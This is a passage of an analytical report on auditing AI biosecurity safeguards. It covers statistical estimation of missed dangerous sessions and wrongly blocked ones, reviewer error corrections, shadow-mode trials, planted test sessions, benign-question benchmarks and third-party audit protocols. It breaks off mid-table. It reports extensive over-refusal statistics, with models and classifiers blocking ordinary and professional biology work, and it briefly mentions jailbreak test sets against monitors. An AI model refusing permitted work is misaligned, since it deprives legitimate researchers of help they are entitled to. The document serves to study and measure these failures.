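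An AI judge can also read every allowed session, which human experts cannot. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, used a judge that correctly recognised 87% of matching comments and 97% of non-matching ones. If a judge were equally accurate on biology, it would flag about 9,300 of the 290,460 allowed sessions, including 52 of the 60 misses. Experts could read these in about 930 hours. But this assumes the judge would catch 87% of real misses, which the developer can't check without real misses to test it on.

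Misses are even harder to estimate among sessions outside biology. The earlier calculations assumed that every dangerous session was among the 300,000 about biology. If experts found no dangerous sessions in 5,000 of the other 9,700,000, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of 5,820 misses there, almost ten times the total number of dangerous sessions in the example. The developer should therefore say that its recall applies only to sessions it recognised as biology.

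### Reviewers' mistakes

Suppose the panel's final labels wrongly mark 0.1% of benign sessions as harmful. Among 5,000 allowed sessions, about five benign ones would then be counted as misses, alongside the one real miss. Scaling up these six gives an estimate of about 350 misses and a recall of 61%. The same error rate has little effect in the blocked sample, where about one of the 943 benign sessions would be mislabeled.

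Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem, because medical tests also produce false positives. It uses the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions they recognise, and their specificity, the share of benign sessions they recognise. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that the observed rate is a mix of true and false finds:

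observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the hypothetical reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and they find six misses in 5,000, the estimated rate is (0.0012 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899, or about 0.022%. That corresponds to 65 misses, close to the true 60.

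The estimate is this accurate partly because the example supplied the exact specificity. If the true specificity were 99.95%, the same six finds would imply about 226 misses. The number of false finds also varies by chance. About 29% of the time, the panel would report four or fewer harmful sessions, and the corrected number of misses would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero, which avoids a negative count but makes the estimate look more reassuring than the data.

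Real studies have had the same difficulty. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of an HIV survey for test error after 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive. The correction lowered the estimated rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 points, partly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity estimate for one dataset came from three labels, and three of the four corrected values were negative.

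More validation data would help, but slowly. If the invented developer tested its reviewers on 100 sessions known to be harmful and 10,000 known to be benign, the corrected estimate of 65 misses would still have a standard error of about 188 by Edwards and colleagues' variance formula. Nearly all of that error comes from the sampling of allowed sessions and the uncertain specificity, so the developer should spend most of its validation labels on benign sessions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the same correction to AI judges, proposes a way to divide the labels to shorten the interval. Several of the methods compared in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* treat sensitivity and specificity as known, so their intervals would be too narrow here.

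The correction also fails if reviewers make more mistakes on live sessions than on the validation set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested AI judges on two different models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 (chance is 1) for the first model's answers but 1.09 for the second's. Using the same correction for two models could reverse which one seemed better. A developer comparing recall from month to month should therefore recheck its reviewers whenever the model or safeguard changes.

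A simpler way to remove false finds is to have a larger panel recheck every session the first reviewers flagged as dangerous. There are only about six, so the panel can spend an hour on each, which adds very little work to the original 5,000 readings. This doesn't recover the dangerous sessions that the first reviewers overlooked, so the developer still has to divide by an estimate of those reviewers' sensitivity, but a 10% error in that estimate matters far less than five false finds for every real one.

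Genuine disagreement among panelists is a different problem, because a formula or a longer discussion may not resolve it. The hypothetical panel disagreed about 2,000 of the 9,000 benign sessions that the safeguard blocked. Counting those 2,000 as correct blocks lowers the false discovery rate from 94.3% to 73.4%, a 21-point change, compared with a sampling error of 1.4 points. More labels would make each figure more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them, so each rate needs its own interval.

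### Sessions that are missing from the logs

A random sample of the logs doesn't represent all traffic, because some sessions are never logged. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it introduces a system that stores data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Some of these customers may be drug companies, whose scientists are the people most likely to be wrongly blocked.

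The developer can still count blocks for these customers without keeping any text. Suppose 1,908 blocked sessions, a fifth of the total, leave no readable record. If experts find that 94.3% of the other 7,632 were benign, the overall false discovery rate is between 75.5%, if none of the unreadable blocks were mistakes, and 95.5%, if all of them were. A customer that stores its own logs could narrow the range by having cleared reviewers label a sample on its premises and send back only the counts.

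Other traffic bypasses the safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic didn't run its biological classifiers on the contractor chats for about eleven months from May 2025. A sample of the classifiers' decisions would have included none of these chats. The developer should start from a list of everything the model answered and then check which sessions a classifier examined.

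Privacy limits what reviewers may read, even when the developer keeps the text. People ask chatbots about their test results and symptoms, and most wouldn't expect a panel of biologists to see the conversation. The developer can remove names and account details, restrict reviewers to a secure system and delete the sample afterwards. But removing too much detail can also remove the context that makes a question look harmless or suspicious. If an AI judge reads everything and passes only a few sessions to human reviewers, fewer users have their conversations read by a person, though those users may disproportionately be biologists and patients.

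The logs also can't contain questions that users decided not to ask, for example after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Suppose the invented developer's professional users would have had another 10,000 benign sessions if they hadn't expected blocks, and the safeguard would have blocked 6,000 of them. Counting those sessions, the false-positive rate would be 4.8%, but the rate calculated from the logs would still be 3.0%.

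Sampling current traffic cannot reveal the questions people avoid asking because of the safeguard. The developer could run the safeguard on conversations from before its launch, as Anthropic did with older sessions for its cybersecurity tests, or ask biologists to keep a diary of the questions they avoided. Older conversations are probably the better source, but they become outdated as people ask newer models for harder things.

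### Trials without blocking

A developer can also avoid deterring users by running a new classifier in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked but lets every session continue. Users don't see its decisions, so they don't rephrase their questions or leave in response. Experts can then read the full answers in every session it would have blocked.

Anthropic tested the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system this way on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that uses more compute, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The sessions that the second stage cleared would be a suitable high-scoring group for experts to sample.

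The trial also complicates the comparison with the 0.38-point increase from January 2025. Sharma and colleagues measured that increase on 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users, so it amounted to 19 extra refusals, and with sampling error the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. In the later paper, an older-style system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, much closer to the new system's 0.05%. Most of the apparent eightfold improvement therefore seems to come from other differences between the two tests, such as the rules, the thresholds or the traffic.

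Shadow mode is especially good for comparing two classifiers. The developer can run both on the same sessions and have experts read only the sessions where the classifiers disagree, since those where they agree can't affect which one makes more mistakes. If the new classifier would allow 7,000 sessions that the old one blocks, and block 50 that the old one allows, experts can read a good sample of the first group and all of the second.

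A safeguard in shadow mode doesn't protect anyone, so for biology the developer should keep the existing safeguard switched on and test the new one behind it. This brings back some of the distortion, because the old safeguard still ends sessions early and drives people away. When it blocks a conversation, the developer never sees the next ten questions that a looser classifier might have allowed.

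### Planting known test items

Since real misses are so scarce, a developer could plant dangerous sessions of its own. Staff would send prewritten sessions through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the safeguard blocked. If it blocked 180 of 200, recall on the planted sessions would be 90%, with an interval from about 85% to 93%. That interval is much narrower than any the sample of 5,000 could provide, and the method needs no reviewers because the developer already knows that every planted session is dangerous.

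The developer can also use the planted sessions to test the reviewers. If it hides 50 of them among the 5,000 allowed sessions and the panel recognises 45, it can estimate the panel's sensitivity at between about 78% and 97%. People who read thousands of harmless conversations in a row probably become careless, and knowing that some are tests might keep them alert. The developer has to remove the planted sessions before it calculates anything about real traffic.

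Planting test items is also the easiest way to find out that part of the system isn't working. Sending one through the contractor chats would have shown on the first day that no classifier was running. Tests on live traffic can catch other faults, like the one in Anthropic's human trial, where participants kept receiving text after the classifier had flagged it.

But the recall figure applies only to the kinds of attack the developer thought to include. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Some were entirely new, but the researchers built the set from published methods, their own attacks and known ways of disguising text, so a real attacker may have found something they had not considered. Test sets can also be too hard. OpenAI deliberately included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version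 of its monitor, so the measured recall of 0.838 may be lower than its recall on ordinary dangerous requests.

Planted items also don't measure how many real dangerous sessions there are. The invented developer could divide its estimated 544 correct blocks by the planted recall of 90% and infer about 60 misses, which is correct in this example. This works only if real dangerous sessions are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If real attackers were better at disguise and true recall were 70%, there would be about 233 misses, but recall on the planted items would still be 90%.

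The two methods are therefore worth using together, with their results reported separately. Planted items can show within a day that an update has broken the safeguard, but only a random sample can find an attack nobody at the company had imagined. If the experts find even one such attack among 5,000 allowed sessions, the developer should add it to the planted set and treat the earlier 90% as too optimistic.

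## Testing a safeguard from outside with benign questions

Sampling live traffic requires conversation logs, which outsiders don't have. They can still measure overblocking with a benign-query audit, by sending a system questions that experts have judged harmless and counting how many it blocks. The auditor doesn't need the confidential criteria, the developer's cooperation or any dangerous material. But the resulting false-positive rate applies only to the questions the auditor chose, and it can vary greatly with that choice. In audits from 2026, the share of legitimate biology questions blocked ranged from almost nothing to about three-quarters, and even for a single model it ranged from zero to a third.

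### Choosing the questions

Exam questions are the easiest source of benign questions, because a textbook question about natural selection is plainly harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test from the week Fable 5 launched, used the first 15 questions in each of eight MMLU subjects. But exam questions are a poor guide to how a safeguard treats professionals, who are more likely to ask why an experiment failed.

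*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used new questions instead. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and gain consensus approval. Of these prompts, 144 are benign, and a model should always answer them. It should refuse the other 398 when they come from the general public. Of those, 249 concern the narrowest and most dangerous topics, and 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists.

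The benign prompts cover 24 themes, with six prompts each. Fourteen themes are ordinary biology, such as immunology or protein engineering. The other ten are near the boundary and consist of harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as biosafety rules or the history of weapons programmes. An audit needs the ordinary questions to measure how much the safeguard hinders most people, and the near-boundary questions because the safeguard is most likely to make mistakes on them.

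Published research is another source of benign questions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 61 routine tasks from the scientific literature. In one, the model has to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. Publication shows that the work is legitimate, but not that a stranger should get help with it, and Wintermute and colleagues concede that even an ideal system might refuse some of these tasks. A stricter audit would ask its experts, as the invented panel was asked, whether each answer is safe to give to a stranger. It would also report disputed tasks separately.

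*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe the same task but name different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a restricted organism. If a system helps with the human protein but refuses the toxin, the target is the likely reason.

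Any mixture of easy and hard questions is partly arbitrary, so an auditor should report each group separately. Suppose an auditor sends the invented developer's model 300 everyday biology questions and 300 professional ones, and the safeguard blocks 3 and 90 of them. The overall rate is 15.5%, about five times the 3.0% in the developer's own traffic. Both figures are correct. Half of the auditor's questions were professional, compared with 6.7% of the developer's benign biology sessions. If the developer published that share, anyone could reweight the audit:

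0.067 × 30% + 0.933 × 1% = 2.9%

The result is this close partly because the example treats one question as equivalent to one session, although a long session gives a safeguard more chances to trigger wrongly. Publishing the share of professional traffic would still be useful, and it would reveal nothing about the criteria.

The auditor also needs enough questions in each group. With 90 blocks in 300 professional questions, the estimated block rate is accurate to within about five percentage points. But 3 blocks in 300 everyday questions are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the auditor would need many more everyday questions to tell a good safeguard from a mediocre one.

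### Running the test

A control model answers the same questions through the same software, which helps rule out faulty wording or a broken connection as the cause of a block. Opus 4.8, the control in the Fable 5 test, answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked none of the test's 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so its blocks on other questions were related to their subject matter.

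An audit also needs a way to recognise models that hardly refuse anything, because such a model can get a perfect score on benign questions without being able to tell them from dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues added 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, and made each one five times. Three of the 19 models refused only one of the 75 attempts.

Testers should ask each question several times, because a system can block it once and answer it the next time. Ali and colleagues warn that this happens even when the tester fixes the setting that controls randomness. Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times, Weidener and colleagues five times, and Wintermute and colleagues three times. The Fable 5 test had only one run. But repetition doesn't make up for a small set of questions. Ten runs of BioTIER's benign prompts produce 1,440 answers from each model, yet a score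 of 76% still has a margin of error of about seven points, because the 144 prompts are only a sample of all possible benign biology questions.

The instructions that accompany a question can affect whether a model refuses as much as the question itself does. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative sets of instructions on 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 points. An auditor should therefore use the same instructions throughout and publish them.

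Blocks by the developer's filter and refusals by the model need separate counts, because the developer would fix them in different ways. In Wintermute and colleagues' test, a filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. The 4% slightly understates the model's caution, because the model saw only the 60% of tasks that got past the filter. It refused about 7% of those. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, gives the general relation. If *P* is the share blocked at the provider's stage and *D* is the share of the remaining questions that a later safeguard blocks, then

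total share blocked = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

Total overblocking can never fall below *P*, however well the later safeguard works. On legitimate questions from a public set called Bio Over-Refusal, Mahato measured a *P* of 33.1% for Opus 4.8, 32.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. A company building a research tool on Opus 4.8 therefore couldn't reduce overblocking on those questions below 33.1% by improving its own filters. Mahato cautions that rates like these don't establish whether a safeguard's policy is correct.

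Auditors can easily miss a fallback from one model to another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 launched, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. An auditor who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

Technical failures can also distort the refusal count. Wintermute and colleagues got no usable result from 509 of their 5,136 runs, and they counted such runs as not blocked. If the failures were spread evenly, a reported refusal rate of 40% would be about 44% among the runs that worked. Marshall and colleagues count an empty answer as a refusal when there is no readable reasoning behind it, which can raise the rate instead. It is better to report refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, as Ali and colleagues did.

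Finally, someone has to grade partial answers. Marshall and colleagues used a jury of three AI models, which agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. The jury counted a response with warnings as an answer if it contained what the user had asked for, and counted generic information that didn't as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues used five grades and found that 15.8% of responses gave only partial help. But they report the lowest refusal rate of any model as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another, probably because their methods and results sections define a refusal differently.

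### Exam questions

The results of the Fable 5 test varied sharply by subject.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, but that rate depends on how many unrelated questions the test included. In the four subjects where it blocked anything, it blocked 43 of 60, or 72%.

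The test's most surprising claim is that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. The numbers are too small to establish this. Suppose the safeguard was equally strict in both subjects and four of the 30 questions got through by chance. The probability that all four would be virology questions is

C(15, 4) / C(30, 4) = 1,365 / 27,405 ≈ 5%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. All four could just as easily have been school biology questions, so the probability of such a lopsided result in either direction is about 10%. This calculation is the two-sided Fisher exact test, and researchers usually want a value below 5% before they claim a difference. If the test had used 30 questions per subject and found the same rates, the value would have been about 0.5%.

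The evidence that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than college medicine is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.6%, though comparing enough pairs of subjects will eventually turn up a striking difference by chance. Fable 5 blocked 15 questions out of 15, and this result is the most useful because it requires no comparison between subjects. Even allowing for chance, it suggests that Fable 5 was blocking at least 78% of questions like these, assuming that the first 15 in the collection are typical.

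Companies that test models' capabilities also counted Fable 5's fallbacks, although they hadn't designed their questions to test safeguards. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a collection of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer-based tasks, reported fallbacks on about 35%. Its pass rates seem to imply that only about 15% of tasks were diverted, since Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, 17.6% of those diverted to Opus and 22.0% overall. The reported 35% and the pass rates may be based on different ways of counting tasks.

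Vals AI's scores on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond allow a better estimate. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when each block counted as a wrong answer. The 37.6-point difference must come from blocked questions that Opus got right, so the safeguard blocked at least 37.6% of the test. It can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.56% correctly. Vals AI's broader index alone would have shown almost no sign of the problem, because the same change in scoring lowered that result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

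### Questions near the boundary

BioTIER's results are more reassuring for most models. More than half of the 52 models answered over 98% of the benign prompts. The exceptions were mostly Anthropic's more heavily safeguarded models. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Opus 4.7 at 78.7%, and several others answered between 86% and 89%. BioTIER didn't test Fable 5.

According to Marshall and colleagues, the errors cluster near the boundary, so the safeguards are too strict there but not broadly restrictive. SecureBio, which produced the benchmark, says in its post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that the wrongly refused prompts mostly weren't about "truly benign biology". The counts by theme only partly support this. The table includes prompts that the model refused in at least seven of the ten runs.

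| Model | Near-boundary prompts refused | Ordinary biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Sonnet 4.6's refusal of 12% of ordinary biology prompts is still a serious problem, and the refused prompts included three of the six on protein engineering. Near-boundary prompts make up 42% of BioTIER's benign set, probably far more than in real traffic. If they made up 10% of benign traffic, Sonnet 4.6's overall refusal rate would fall from 23% to about 15%, and almost three-quarters of those refusals would be of ordinary biology prompts.

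A model's score on benign prompts is also hard to interpret without its score on risky ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the best models on the benign set, but it refused only 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Weidener and colleagues combine the two rates as Youden's *J*, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* of the models they tested, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so its extra refusals must have been of benign prompts.

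A safeguard can have a good *J* and still place a heavy burden on legitimate users. Mahato tested two safeguard configurations built on Opus with 104 pairs of benign and risky questions. Both clearly blocked the risky questions more often than the benign ones, but the upper limits on the share of benign questions blocked were 52% and 41%, well above the 20% maximum set in advance. The invented developer, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, would have an excellent *J* of 0.87, even though 94% of its blocks are wrong. *J* doesn't account for the base rate, so it can't replace recall and the false-positive rate.

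Developers can run paired tests like these themselves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Publishing the two rates together is good practice, but these are averages over several categories of harm, so neither shows how the model handles biology requests.

### Research tasks with data files

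Wintermute and colleagues tested agents, models that use software tools and work through a task in several steps. Most tasks came with files, such as protein structures or experimental data. Alongside the 61 routine tasks, they wrote 46 fictional ones with a concealed hazard that only closer analysis reveals. They ran both sets on 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that operates it.

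Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than those with concealed hazards. Provider filters caused most of the refusals. A single block matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because it can end a long piece of work.

This is a poor result, but the second range doesn't measure recall on ordinary dangerous requests. The experts deliberately avoided alarming language in the tasks with concealed hazards, while many routine tasks mention pathogens or toxins for good scientific reasons. Several of the same Claude models also refused all 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests in Weidener and colleagues' test, so they can evidently recognise at least some plain requests for harm.

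The two refusal rates were closely correlated across configurations (*r* = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Wintermute and colleagues take this as evidence that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. That may be right, but the correlation would also appear if some systems were stricter than others about everything. The higher refusal rate on legitimate work is better evidence for their explanation.

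The result also depends on whether the agent is asked to do a task or to judge it. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents only to judge whether the routine tasks were acceptable, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of them, compared with 4% when it had to carry them out. An auditor who wants to measure what users experience should therefore ask the system to do the task rather than judge it.

An outside tester usually can't tell which part of a safeguard blocked a request. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* addresses this by testing six downloadable classifiers on their own, with 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of those with concealed hazards. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the hazards but blocked 55% of the routine tasks. Nemotron blocked about 12% of the routine tasks but caught 9% of the hazards.

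The blocked tasks tended to mention a disease. Five of the six classifiers blocked a task involving a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, which isn't infectious. Some of the stated reasons were clearly wrong. Qwen3Guard labelled a malaria-control project as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 labelled an Ebola diagnostic test as misuse of a code interpreter. A developer that counted only blocks would miss mistakes like these, so an audit should record the stated reason whenever the classifier gives one.

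Another classifier, Shieldstral, gives each text a score and lets the user choose the threshold. LatchBio found that a randomly chosen hazard scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The test used so few tasks that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, so Shieldstral may have performed at chance level.

LatchBio's title is also broader than its evidence. The classifiers it tested aren't the ones behind Claude or ChatGPT, most have no special training in biology, and a real safeguard has other layers. The test is more useful as an example of what auditors could learn if developers let them examine one layer at a time.

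### Why the results differ so much

Opus 4.8 appears in several of these audits, which makes it possible to compare results without changing the model.

| Questions | Share that Opus 4.8 blocked or refused |
|---|---|
| 120 exam questions, half of them on biology, chemistry or medicine | 0% |
| BioTIER's 144 benign prompts | 11–14% |
| Legitimate questions in Bio Over-Refusal | 33%, counting only provider blocks |
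| 61 routine research tasks with data files | Up to 74%, the highest rate among Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 |

The type of question explains much of this. An exam question needs only a letter, but a research task may require a detailed protocol, which is more useful to everyone, including an attacker. Agents also read files, call tools and produce long outputs, so a filter has many more opportunities to block something. The table shows that Opus 4.8 was a good control for the exam questions, but it blocks many research tasks itself and so would be a bad control for those.

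Some of the difference comes from who classified the tasks. Wintermute and colleagues count a task as routine if it would fit into published research. Marshall and colleagues say a model should refuse to discuss general methods for engineering viruses and toxins in detail with the general public, even though scientists regularly publish such work. The 74% figure might therefore be lower if BioTIER's experts relabelled the tasks.

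Weidener and colleagues' labels have the same problem. The researchers assigned risk levels from lists of organisms and toxins, so a request to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin counts as dual-use, even though it could lead to an antidote. Anyone who thinks a model should help with antidotes would consider some of the blocking that raises *J* to be overblocking.

The Fable 5 test took place in June, before Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August, so the 36% figure applies to the earlier version of the safeguard. Rerunning the same 120 questions would take little effort and would give outsiders a rough check on Anthropic's claim of an 85% reduction.

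### Changes between runs

Marshall and colleagues measured how quickly results go out of date. On 2 July 2026, they repeated BioTIER on four models they had first tested in May.

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Risky prompts refused in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 points |
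| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | Almost none |

The prompts and grading were the same both times, so the choice of questions can't explain the changes. Gemini's change probably came from a new filter, since none of its refusals came from a filter in May and nearly all of them did in July. The reason the other two models became more permissive is less clear. The model names stayed the same, and a customer would have had no obvious sign that the safeguards had changed.

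The share of benign prompts that each model answered changed by at most about two percentage points. This is encouraging because it shows that Google, Gemini's developer, could strengthen a safeguard considerably without blocking many more harmless questions. But an audit using benign queries alone would have missed all three changes. If the invented developer's recall fell from 90% to 75% while its false-positive rate stayed at 3%, an outsider testing only harmless questions would find no change.

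An auditor should give the date and, where possible, the safeguard's version with every result. Repeating a fixed set of questions every month would also help. Because the questions stay the same, even a fairly small set can reveal a large change, such as a new filter. A single annual audit would mostly describe safeguards that had since changed.

### Training to the test

A drawback of fixed questions is that developers can train on them, even in good faith. If an audit shows that a classifier blocks a question about giraffes and natural selection, adding that question to the training data is a sensible repair. But the classifier may then allow that question while still blocking others like it, and the next audit will make the improvement look larger than it is.

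The standard defence is to keep some questions private. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 benign questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest. If the invented developer's safeguard later blocks 1% of the published questions and 6% of the private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the random split made the two halves about equally difficult. The 6% is the better estimate of how often the safeguard blocks benign questions. Marshall and colleagues have kept a hold-out set for this purpose.

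An auditor reveals its private questions to the developer by using them. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to use its private questions under those terms. A biology auditor faces the same choice and may need a written promise that the developer won't train on the audit. Without one, it should replace some of the questions after each run. A developer that recognised the auditor's account could also treat the auditor differently from ordinary users.

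Another reason researchers restrict the risky half of a test is that a list of dangerous questions, together with the models that answer each one, would guide an attacker. SecureBio therefore gives BioTIER's prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, and Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme on which nearly all the models failed. Wintermute and colleagues released two example tasks and restricted access to the other 105. Weidener and colleagues published their 141 main prompts but withheld the 15 that every model should refuse. They released digital fingerprints of those 15 so that anyone who obtains the text through approved channels can check that nobody has altered it.

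These restrictions recreate, on a smaller scale, the problem that audits are supposed to solve, because outsiders can't check most of the labels. A biologist who thinks BioTIER's experts drew the line in the wrong place can read only the names of the themes and a few sample prompts. The benign questions would be easier to publish, because they are harmless and are hidden only to keep systems from being trained on them. An auditor could publish each batch of benign questions when it retires them, along with the experts' labels and each system's responses. Outsiders could then check old results while the questions in current use stayed private.

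## Letting a third party sample real decisions

In third-party sampling, an outside reviewer draws real decisions at random, and experts label them under a confidentiality agreement. Only the error rates are published, so the criteria and conversations stay private. This shows how often a safeguard blocks real users, which an audit with harmless test questions can't do, and readers don't have to trust a developer's own choice of sessions and labels. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders examine parts of their systems, but neither appears to have published an outside count of wrongly blocked biology questions.

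### A workable protocol

The audit should start from a specific claim that could prove false. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo wrote its principles for models that covertly work against their developers, but the approach also suits biology safeguards. The invented developer could claim that its safeguard wrongly blocks 3.0% of benign biology sessions and catches 90% of dangerous ones.

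The developer shouldn't choose the reviewer alone. A body funded by several developers or by a government could appoint one for a fixed term of, say, three years and set the fee before anyone draws a sample. The labelling isn't very expensive. If two biologists each spend three minutes on each of the 1,000 blocked and 5,000 allowed sessions in the earlier example, they need a total of 600 hours, which would cost $120,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

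Until such a body exists, the developer could pay the reviewer directly under strict conditions. More than 100 researchers and other specialists proposed such conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026): no AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates, and no payment should depend on the findings.

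The reviewer should draw the sample. The developer first hands over a numbered list of the month's biology sessions, showing which ones the safeguard blocked but none of the text. The reviewer compares the total with a separate record, such as the servers' count of answered requests, and only then picks random numbers to select which sessions to read. This keeps the developer from altering the sample in advance. If the invented developer drew the sample itself and left out professional biologists, perhaps because their contracts restrict access, its false-positive rate would appear to be 1.1% instead of 3.0%.

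Sometimes a developer has a good reason to withhold a session the reviewer has drawn. The reviewer should publish the number withheld, because even a few can change the results substantially. Suppose the invented developer withholds five of the 5,000 allowed sessions, and the experts find one miss among the rest. If all five were also misses, the estimated number of misses would rise from 58 to about 349, and recall would fall from 90% to 61%.

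The reviewer needs two groups of people, because nobody can judge a session with fresh eyes after reading the developer's rules.

| | Blind panel | Criteria reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| User's query and the conversation around it | Yes | Yes |
| The full-strength model's answer | Yes | Yes |
| The safeguard's decision and the classifier's score | No | Yes |
| Confidential criteria | No | Yes |
| Suitable members | Working biologists, clinicians and biosecurity specialists | Two or three people trusted with the full rules |

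The text of the sampled sessions should stay on the developer's systems, in a secure environment that doesn't allow copying. The reviewer takes away only the session numbers, labels and counts. The developer keeps the sessions until both sides have settled any dispute about the results, then deletes the copies it made for the audit.

Users should know that an outside reviewer may read their conversations. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because an unusual mutation can identify a patient and an unannounced drug target can identify a company. Panel members should declare their employers and decline to review any session that might reveal a competitor's research. If they find what looks like a real attempt to make a weapon, they should report it to the developer immediately rather than at the end of the audit.

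The contract should also allow the reviewer to publish, without the developer's approval, the sample sizes, the error rates with their margins of error, the number of sessions withheld, how often the experts disagreed, and the terms of the reviewer's access. The developer could have two weeks to request the removal of anything that reveals the criteria, a user's identity or dangerous technical detail, but it couldn't have a number removed for being embarrassing.

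The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) are much more restrictive. Testers need written approval before they publish, and OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt makes an exception for results from publicly released models, but that exception probably doesn't cover users' conversations from OpenAI's logs.

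SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER, works on terms that suit an audit better. It controls the methods, analysis and write-up of its public reports, and developers can request redactions only for confidential business information. A biology audit would also need to allow redactions for hazardous details.

### Checking the rules and checking the boundary

The criteria reviewers test whether the safeguard follows the developer's rules, and the blind panel tests whether what it blocks and allows is reasonable. A full audit needs both, because the criteria reviewers would accept a block that correctly applies a bad rule, and the blind panel can't tell whether a block it considers wrong came from a bad rule or a faulty classifier.

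Suppose both groups examine the invented developer's 1,000 sampled blocks.

| Blind panel | Criteria reviewers | Sessions | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be blocked | Rules require a block | 57 | None |
| Benign | Rules require a block | 734 | Reconsider the rules or the safety margin |
| Benign | Rules allow it | 209 | Retrain the classifier |

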